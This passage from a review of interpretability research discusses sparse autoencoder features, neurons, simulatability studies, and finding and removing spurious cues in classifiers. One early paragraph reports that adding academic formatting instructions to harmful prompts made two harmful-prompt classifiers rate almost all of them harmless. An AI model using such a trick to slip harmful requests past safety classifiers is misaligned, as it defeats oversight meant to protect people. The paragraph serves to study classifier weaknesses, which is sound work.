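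A classifier that used only the reconstruction error did about as well as the others. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may cause this by shrinking the activations, which leaves a little of every feature in the error. A classifier can use these remnants by giving them large weights. An explanation that lists active features could therefore omit information that the model uses.

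Dictionary features also revealed a misleading cue that raw dimensions did not. The researchers noticed that a feature for academic formatting instructions counted toward a harmless rating in their classifier. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both their classifier and the one that did not use the dictionary rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases chosen by looking at the most heavily weighted raw dimensions were far less effective.

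Later evidence on practical tasks has been less favorable to dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a case study in sparse probing, as evidence that dictionaries generalize poorly. They also cite two studies from 2025, one by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as evidence that other methods often outperform dictionaries.

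These are good reasons not to use a dictionary as a detector, but a medical coder already has a classifier trained with labels to suggest codes, and wants to know why it suggested a particular one. A second classifier without readable parts would not help explain the suggestion, however accurate it was.

### Whether a second dictionary gives the same features

The study of medical event sequences already suggested that many features do not reappear when a dictionary is retrained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how features depend on the amount of training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each feature of a dictionary trained on less data with a feature of one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as reproduced if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by directions gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7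 on both. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK features reproduced | ReLU features reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that selects the strongest activations across a batch of tokens instead of for each token separately. With 25 million tokens, the rebuilt embeddings preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with the full data, and probing scores were close to the full-data scores even with 5 million. Some readability scores were higher with less data. Test results are therefore good long before the features stop changing.

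Weakly matched features can have entirely different descriptions. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data feature responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The figures may even overstate how similar independently trained dictionaries are. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which suggests that training started from the same random values. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions were still close to their starting points after a tenth of training, so a shared start could make the two dictionaries more alike. It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the smaller amount of data. Comparing two independent dictionaries trained on all 500 million tokens would help answer both questions.

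Ghosh and colleagues also prove that reduced-data and full-data dictionaries converge as the data grows, but only under several conditions. One condition is that a single set of features is best for the training goal, and nobody knows whether this condition holds for language models.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier studies found that dictionaries trained from different random starts learn substantially different features but cover similar regions of the embedding space. A 2026 study they cite found that the unstable features carry little information about the model's predictions. If so, retraining might mostly divide the same information differently. For example, one dictionary might attribute 1.5 logits to "failed wound healing", while another attributes 0.8 to "surgical wounds" and 0.7 to "poor healing". Both totals would be correct, but a coder would see different reasons for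 the same prediction.

### Features that miss similar texts

The description "failure of wound healing" suggests that the feature is active whenever a note describes a wound that fails to heal. Researchers cannot confirm this from the passages they use to write descriptions, because the feature was active in all of them.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests a feature's sensitivity by showing a language model 15 passages that activate the feature and having it write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the feature. The method uses no description of the feature, so a bad description cannot lower the score.

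In a dictionary with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested were highly readable. All but 82 (6%) of these were active on more than half of the new passages, while 23 (2%) were active on a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, the researchers rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating passages, so the language model's writing does not explain the failures.

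Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. These averages are probably too high, because the test excluded features that were rare or needed a long context. In the largest dictionaries, 79% of features were excluded.

One known cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a general feature is inactive because a more specific one has taken its place. For example, a feature for mathematics may not respond to a passage about algebra. Tian and colleagues list absorption among several problems that appear as dictionaries grow. Other problems they list are features that split into narrower ones and features that combine several concepts. They cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) for the features that combine concepts. No dictionary size seems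 to give a single correct list of concepts.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to TopK dictionaries, in which a feature had to stay active when the text was paraphrased. They varied the dictionary size and the number of features allowed to be active (k) separately, mainly in GPT-2. For rare features, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

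The cause is the same cutoff that made Li's attribution graphs unreliable. With k = 128, many features are only just strong enough to be selected, and a small change in wording can push them below the cutoff. Paraphrasing deactivated 94% of the features closest to the cutoff but under 1% of those farthest from it. Training the dictionary to preserve the order of features near the cutoff raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points.

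Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger and rises slightly when more features are active, while Huang and colleagues found that size has no effect and that sensitivity drops sharply when more features are active. Their dictionaries differed too much for a direct comparison. Tian's largest dictionaries had a million features and no fixed number active per token, while Huang's had at most 12,288 features and a strict limit on how many could be active. The tests also differed, because one used new texts on the same theme and the other used paraphrases.

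### Single neurons as a third unit

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable. The neurons in question are units inside each layer of a language model. Neuron j computes an activation aⱼ from the embedding at a position and adds a fixed vector vⱼ in proportion:

new embedding = old embedding + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

This looks like the formula for rebuilding an embedding from dictionary features, but it has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model. Neurons also require no extra training and change only if the model does. If they were mostly readable, they would be a third candidate for explaining predictions, alongside tokens and dictionary features.

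*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes the claim in its title as a working hypothesis. It returns to the image model that first persuaded many researchers that networks were not clean. One neuron in that model responded to both cats and cars, which seemed an arbitrary mixture. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also attributes the model's unreadable last layer to its architecture. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

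The essay claims that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide technical support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reporting that neurons are sparse, can be described briefly, and behave predictably.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two Anthropic researchers, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the embedding instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes "John" more likely both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once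 about 1% of the time or less.

More than 1% of neurons could still have several meanings despite that 99% figure, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another without ever contributing both together. This matters little when explaining a single prediction, as long as the explanation gives the meaning that applies there, but it matters more when describing the neuron in general.

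*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) questions how far the findings depend on the texts used to study the neurons.

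The most concrete objection concerns the number of neurons. In the parts of the model that process each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. Another pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result comes from a single model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed under the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

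A complete explanation could therefore include thousands of neurons for a single token, even if each one were readable. Explaining one label might take far fewer, since these experiments required the model to keep predicting ordinary text well. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

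Even if neurons were readable, there could still be superposition in embeddings. A language model has more neurons than its embeddings have dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add must overlap. Reading the wound information directly from the embedding at "and" would be as hard as before, so a researcher would instead look at which neurons had added to that embedding. But attention layers also add to embeddings, so neurons cannot account for everything in them.

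Neurons have been useful in some applications. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text without labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained with labels. The single dimensions that did poorly in the AutoCodeDL study were numbers in the embedding rather than neurons, so those results are not evidence against neurons. A fair comparison would explain the same codes with both neurons and features.

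### Which objections affect explanations of predictions

Some of these findings directly undermine feature explanations, while others matter mainly to people who want to catalog a model's concepts or monitor its behavior.

| Finding | Explaining one prediction | Other uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly random dictionaries do nearly as well on many tests | High scores do not validate the features in an explanation | Serious for claims to have found the model's own concepts |
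| Random models have readable features | Serious if a description only names a word | Serious for readability scores as a measure of progress |
| Classifiers trained with labels detect as well or better | Minor, because they give no readable reason | Often decisive for detection |
| The reconstruction error can predict the label | Serious, because the list of features may be incomplete | Serious for monitoring that relies on features alone |
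| Retraining changes many features | Measured effects stand, but the stated reasons may change | Serious for catalogs of concepts |
| Features miss similar texts | Minor for active features, but an inactive one proves little | Serious for monitoring |

Researchers can easily check for two of the serious problems in an individual case. They can measure how much of a prediction depends on the reconstruction error by removing the error and running the rest of the model. They can also explain the same prediction with a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, and report only the reasons that appear in both.

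## Studies of predicting what the model will do

In the medical coding studies, experts spotted intruders among a feature's top tokens and matched features to codes, but they were not asked to predict which codes the model would assign to a new note. Simulatability studies test whether people can make such predictions, because someone who understands a model should be able to anticipate its outputs, including its mistakes.

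### How a simulatability study works

The usual version, called forward simulation, has two phases:

- **Learning:** Participants see texts with the model's predictions. One group also sees explanations, and a control group does not.
- **Test:** Both groups see new texts without explanations and predict the model's output for each.

The result is the difference between the groups:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

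Accuracy here means how often a person's prediction matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. These studies need a control group that sees the examples without explanations, because people learn a lot from the examples alone.

The test phase leaves out explanations because they often reveal the answer. If green marks words that favor a positive label and red marks words against it, a participant can count the green words. A feature called "failure of wound healing" would also reveal a wound code. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) list three earlier studies that used the same texts for explanation and prediction. The machine translation test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues has the same limitation by design, because the new network received attribution scores for the sentences it had to translate.

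The test texts also need to include enough texts that the model got wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanations and always gives the correct label will predict the model's output 90% of the time. If the model got half the test texts wrong, this strategy scores only 50%.

In another version, called counterfactual simulation, participants see a text with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an edited copy. A coder might predict whether the model would still assign a wound code if the word "dehiscence" were removed. Participants can keep the explanation in view because it concerns the original text, provided that the edits change the output about half the time.

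### Word highlights and students' predictions

The main human studies of token highlighting date from 2020 to 2022. Their designs are still useful, but their results may not hold for current models. Hase and Bansal's text classifier, for instance, was an LSTM with an accuracy of 81%.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers collected 2,166 answers about two classifiers, one that classified sentences from movie reviews and one that predicted people's income from census records. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs again.

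LIME gave the students five words or other input features, each with a weight. Anchor gave them a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, for the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

| Explanation | Movie reviews | Census records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
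| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| A similar training example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No explanation clearly helped with text, where students correctly predicted about 63% of outputs before seeing explanations. But the margins of error are wide enough that LIME could have raised accuracy by 10 points or lowered it by almost 9. LIME's gain on census records is the only significant result, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The study also had no group that studied the examples twice without explanations, so any gain could come partly from seeing the examples again.

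A list of word scores can mislead people about how a model will respond to an edit. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" switched the rating to negative. LIME's explanation had listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, so students had little reason to expect a change. Across all explanation types, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

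Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, although it barely changed how accurately students predicted the model's output. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model better when they rated explanations higher. So a coder's approval of an explanation is poor evidence that the coder can now predict what the model will do.

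### How people misread highlighting

One possible reason for the small gains is that people do not read highlights as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed participants sentences with words in different shades of red and asked how important a particular word was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They ran three studies:

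- 50 crowdworkers rated English reviews with random shading.
- 25 German speakers rated German sentences, also with random shading.
- 60 participants rated English reviews, with scores from Integrated Gradients.

The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But word length also affected the ratings in all three studies. In the first, participants rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because those words had a larger colored area. Participants also gave higher ratings to words with strong sentiment, which suggests that they mixed their own judgment with the model's. One participant gave a period a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". A coder who sees "and" highlighted may discount it in the same way, even if the highlight is accurate.

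*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects, including the one from word length, with SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the word-length effect but left most of the other distortions. None of these studies asked participants to predict outputs, so it is unclear how much the misreadings would affect such predictions.

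### Highlighting sentences instead of words

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested whether highlighting sentences instead of words helps. Crowdworkers judged whether movie reviews were positive and whether Wikipedia articles were promotional. They saw the text either without highlights or with about 10% of it highlighted, as individual words or as whole sentences.

| Highlighting | Accuracy, reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Average time, Wikipedia |
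| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

Accuracy was higher with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both datasets, as one would expect if single words are too small a unit. The paper calls this improvement significant, but neither difference (p = 0.03 and p = 0.10) meets its corrected threshold of 0.017. The fall from 87% to 80% with highlighted words is better supported, because with 2,150 answers across the three groups it is unlikely to be chance unless answers from the same person were strongly related.

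This study measures accuracy as agreement with the true label rather than with the model's prediction. Zafar and colleagues argue that the two are nearly the same because their models were almost always right, and that users usually want the correct answer. But participants saw the highlights while answering, so the study measures whether highlights help people make a decision, which is close to a medical coder's task. It does not measure whether people learned how the model behaves.

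### ConSim and simulated users

Human studies are too expensive for comparing many explanation methods. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human participants with a language model, mainly GPT-4o mini. Its main experiment cost about $7 and covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method, prompt and other choices (23,360 according to the appendix).

The four datasets were short biographies labeled by occupation, two sets of movie reviews, and tweets labeled by emotion. The five classifiers were DistilBERT and T5, each in an ordinary and a modified version, and Llama 3 8B. In the fullest version, the simulated user received:

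- a description of the task
- the most important features for each label
- 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and the features behind them
- 20 new texts, without explanations, for which it had to predict the classifier's output

The classifier had mislabeled half of the 40 texts. The features came from the embedding just before the final classification step. Each feature appeared as a list of the words that activated it most strongly, with a symbol from "--" to "++" showing how much it counted for or against a label.

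Poché and colleagues compared methods in pairs under otherwise identical settings and ranked each method by how many others it beat or tied. The table shows the ranks with GPT-4o mini as the user.

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
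| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single embedding dimensions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The researchers could use matrix factorization only on versions of DistilBERT and T5 that they had retrained to produce embeddings without negative numbers. It came first on the retrained T5, but single dimensions came first on the retrained DistilBERT. For an ordinary classifier, the relevant result is the tie between sparse autoencoders and ICA.

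On IMDB reviews, only matrix factorization ranked above the baseline of no explanation, and sparse autoencoders ranked below it. Poché and colleagues note that they used an older autoencoder design, so their results probably understate what newer designs can do.

Lists of top words generally worked better than short feature labels, which the researchers chose from candidates written by OpenAI's o1 model. People usually see dictionary features with a short description, which may be easier to read than a word list but less useful for predicting what the model will do.

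Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the real class names in the prompt, such as "surgeon", with labels like "Class_0". With the real names, explanations made no detectable difference. GPT-4o mini seems to have classified the texts itself in that case instead of working out what the classifier would do.

Poché and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no proof that human participants would produce the same ranking. ConSim did not include token attribution, so it could not show whether features are more useful than highlighted words.

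### Features and token scores side by side

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to ConSim with the same first author, broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking. It then added token scores, comparing sparse autoencoder features with LIME's word scores and with written rationales. It used six datasets, with four fairly small language models as simulated users.

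With real class names, features usually raised accuracy by one to three points for three of the four simulated users. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. For the other three, LIME's gains were smaller and significant only for Qwen 3.5 9B. The choice of LIME over other token methods probably mattered little, since its average lead over them was at most 0.4 points and never significant.

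This appears to be the closest existing comparison of the two kinds of explanation on this question, and it slightly favors features. But the prompts with features also listed the most important features for each label across all texts, while the prompts with LIME explained only the individual examples. The advantage could therefore come from that list. In a fairer comparison, the prompts with LIME would also have listed the words with the highest average scores for each label.

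The simulated users also made little use of the explanations. On IMDB, they gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time when given only the class names. Their answers matched the classifier's in only 45% to 53% of cases, about the same as always giving the correct label. Another test used a classifier that distinguished between dentists, physicians and surgeons. The autoencoder's main feature for dentists had top words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Accuracy was 71.2% with both methods.

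Hiding the class names creates a different problem. If the top words for "Class_0" are "D.D.S." and "teeth", the simulated user can infer that the class is dentists and classify the texts itself. To show this, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues added a sham method that gave each class's real name as its only "feature". The name contains no information about how the classifier works, yet with hidden names the sham method outperformed every real method. It raised average accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanation, compared with 11.6 points for the sparse autoencoder. ConSim's positive results may also largely come from explanations revealing the class names.

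Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Future tests should probably use tasks like this, where knowing the labels is not enough to guess the output.

Sun trains a separate network on each type of explanation instead of prompting, and compares each with a network trained without explanations. Sun gives the networks trained on explanations the same number of unique explanation tokens, so no type can do better just by supplying more text.

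### Whether simulated users resemble people

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one human study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. This result was ConSim's main support for using simulated users, although the study compared causal and counterfactual explanations, not features or highlights.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. They explain when a simulated user can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the simulated user's errors. The order is sure to be right if

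|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 61% with another. If a simulated user scores 10 points too high with the first and 8 points too high with the second, it gets 74% and 69%, and ranks the explanations in the same order as people do. If it instead scores 14 points too high with the second, it gets 75% and wrongly ranks that explanation first.

Small differences in how well explanations work for people are therefore the hardest to reproduce with simulated users. In one of the five studies, healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve a model, and some of the kinds gave similar results. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models tended to agree with the human ranking, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. If people's results with highlights and features also differ by only a few points, simulated users could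 easily rank the two in the wrong order.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people predicted a language model's answers to edited questions more accurately after reading the model's own explanations. The size of the benefit depended on the kind of edit. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), by the same researchers, compared such explanations with token scores put into words. According to Poché, Jourdan and colleagues' summary, step-by-step reasoning from the model was substantially more helpful than the token scores. Sentences may be easier to use than scores, so a study comparing features with highlights should give prose explanations to both groups or to neither.

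### The missing human trial

No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare token highlights with dictionary features on this task. *Proto-lm* (2023) came fairly close by comparing token attribution with explanations that show similar training examples. But annotators seem to have seen explanations of the same outputs they were predicting, which could have given away the answers.

A suitable trial would randomly assign participants to five groups. All of them would study the same texts and predictions, but with different explanations:

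| Group | Explanations in the learning phase | What the group is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | None | Measures what people learn from examples alone |
| Tokens | Highlighted words, and the top words for each label | Tests token attribution |
| Features | Active features with descriptions, and the top features for each label | Tests the dictionary |
| Random directions | The same display as for features, but made from random directions | Tests whether training the dictionary matters |
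| Label meanings | A short definition of each label | Measures the benefit of understanding the labels better |

If the feature group beat the token group but not the random-direction group, its advantage over the token group would be due to the format of the explanation rather than the dictionary.

The main outcome would be how often participants correctly predict the model's output on new texts shown without explanations. The model should have been wrong on half of these texts, and results should be reported separately for the two halves. A second test could use edited texts, such as a medical note with the word "dehiscence" deleted. Crowdworkers could take part if the topics were ordinary, but a trial on medical codes would need professional coders.

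The researchers would also have to rule out several other reasons for a difference:

- **Quality of the methods:** A poor attribution method could lose to a good dictionary, or the reverse. Both should first pass deletion or ablation tests on the model in question.
- **Amount of information:** The explanations should take about as long to read in each group.
- **Label names:** Descriptions and word lists should not contain the label or a synonym.
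- **Display:** Bar charts would avoid the bias toward long words.
- **Luck in training:** At least two dictionaries from different random starts would show whether the result depends on one training run.

Prediction studies could use an existing interface. SAEfarer, a tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), displays a feature's example passages and its relationship to the predicted labels.

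The trial would have to be much larger than Hase and Bansal's, which had 190 answers for LIME on text. If accuracy is around 65%, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 1,400 independent answers per group. At 32 answers per person, each group would need at least 45 people, and more because answers from the same person are correlated. Detecting a 3-point difference, which is at the top of the range that features usually achieved with simulated users, would take about 4,000 answers per group.

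## Studies of finding errors and unwanted cues

A model might assign a wound code partly because a note follows the template used for surgical notes. Someone could predict the model's codes well without noticing this, since the template and the wounds usually occur together. The fault shows only when one occurs without the other, for example when another ward adopts the template. An explanation is useful if it leads people to a fault they did not know about, or lets them remove it. A single discovery can justify the effort, even if the explanation doesn't help people predict the model's usual outputs.

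Finding a fault and removing it are separate tasks, as Wu and colleagues' attempt to repair one of DILA's codes showed.

### Cues that nobody has pointed out

In the planted-shortcut tests, the researchers knew which words to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) asked whether explanations also help people who do not know what to look for. The study used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the cue to other images changed these models' predictions to the associated class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

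The table shows how closely heatmaps for tagged images resembled an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag (1 means identical).

| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores it | Knees, uses | Knees, ignores | Dogs, uses | Dogs, ignores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
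| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model used it, but often marked it nearly as clearly when the model ignored it. Someone who found the tag this way could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

A heatmap can also show the tag only in images that contain it, so people who inspect only untagged images will not find it. The same would be true of a phrase that appears in one clinical note in a hundred.

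Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible unwanted cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
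| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The scores came from Kim and colleagues' method, which can only test concepts that somebody has listed. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning. That conclusion is slightly too harsh, since all three kinds of explanation lowered these people's rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But the training images lowered their rating of the sound model just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about some methods and proposes a measure that compares all types of explanation on unknown cues.

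### Highlighting and unwanted cues in text

There is less evidence for text. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), practitioners looked for artificial cues in movie reviews, such as certain pronouns that the researchers had inserted into every positive review. Those who saw only influential training examples mostly gave up early, because they had no highlighted words to narrow the search and had to work out for themselves why a long review was influential.

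A larger study concerns hate-speech detection. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured how unfair a prediction is by swapping the words that name a social group:

unfairness = |f(text) − average f(text with another group's words)|,

where f is the probability of the predicted label. They then checked whether predictions with high unfairness also had high token scores on those words. The best methods did this well. Leave-one-out worked best on BERT, and the overall size of the gradient worked best on Qwen3-4B, a newer language model. Averaging the numbers in the gradient did much worse, as it had in the planted-shortcut tests. More faithful methods were not consistently better at detecting bias.

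Token scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, although using them as a training signal did help to reduce bias.

This study does not test discovery either, because Wang and colleagues started from a list of words for race, gender and religion. Anyone with such a list can swap the words and measure the unfairness directly, without an explanation. It is unsurprising that leave-one-out succeeds, since it deletes the same words that the unfairness measure replaces.

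### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known attempt to repair a text classifier with dictionary features is SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used short professional biographies and Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The experiment had five steps:

- They trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly.
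- They estimated how much each dictionary feature affected the classifier, using a version of Integrated Gradients, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
- They read passages that activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They kept a feature for words like "nurse" and "RN", but rejected one that responds to female-related words and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. In total they rejected 55.
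- They set the rejected features to zero.
- Optionally, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
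| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ideal: trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining matched the ideal classifier's overall accuracy without using any labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The researchers also judged the features well, since removing the ones they chose gave 88.5% accuracy, the same as removing the 55 features identified as most important for gender using labeled, balanced data.

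The neuron baseline did worse despite having an unfair advantage. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons by reading passages, so they used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove. Raters gave the most important features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons. However, the "neurons" included single numbers in the embeddings, so the result does not settle newer claims that actual neurons are interpretable.

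The experiment also worked on the larger Gemma 2 2B, where removing features raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0% and retraining raised it to 95.0%. Removing random dictionary features had almost no effect on either model, so the choice of features mattered.

SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance, but the experiment did not test this, because the people judging the features had chosen the biographies so that gender would be the cue. A stronger example of discovery is the academic formatting cue that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed in their classifier for prompts about biological weapons.

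### Would deleting "she" have worked as well?

Many of the features in the SHIFT experiment simply detect gendered pronouns or names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests whether the dictionary was necessary. The table compares its results with the original ones.

| Removed | Profession | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
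| Only the 10 features at the initial embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 features, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Gendered words, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The initial embedding of a token is the same in every document, so removing features there is much like deleting words. Removing those ten features alone produced most of the improvement. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, where accuracy was 86% when features were removed only from the initial embeddings and 88% when they were removed from all locations.

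Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biased training texts, without using a dictionary, gave 93.7% when the classifier read layer 1 and 86.5% when it read layer 4, the layer used in the original experiment. The fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, because both methods then train a classifier on altered inputs. SHIFT did better at layer 4, and word deletion caught up at layer 1. A developer who has only biased texts could not measure which layer works better, so this slightly favors SHIFT.

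A commenter on the post accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but pointed out that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody had noticed, while deletion requires knowing which words to delete. The commenter is right about deletion, but token attribution could probably expose such a cue too. If a classifier relies on "she" and "he", averaging token scores over a few hundred biographies should rank both words near the top. Nobody appears to have tested this, although token attribution is the obvious alternative to SHIFT.

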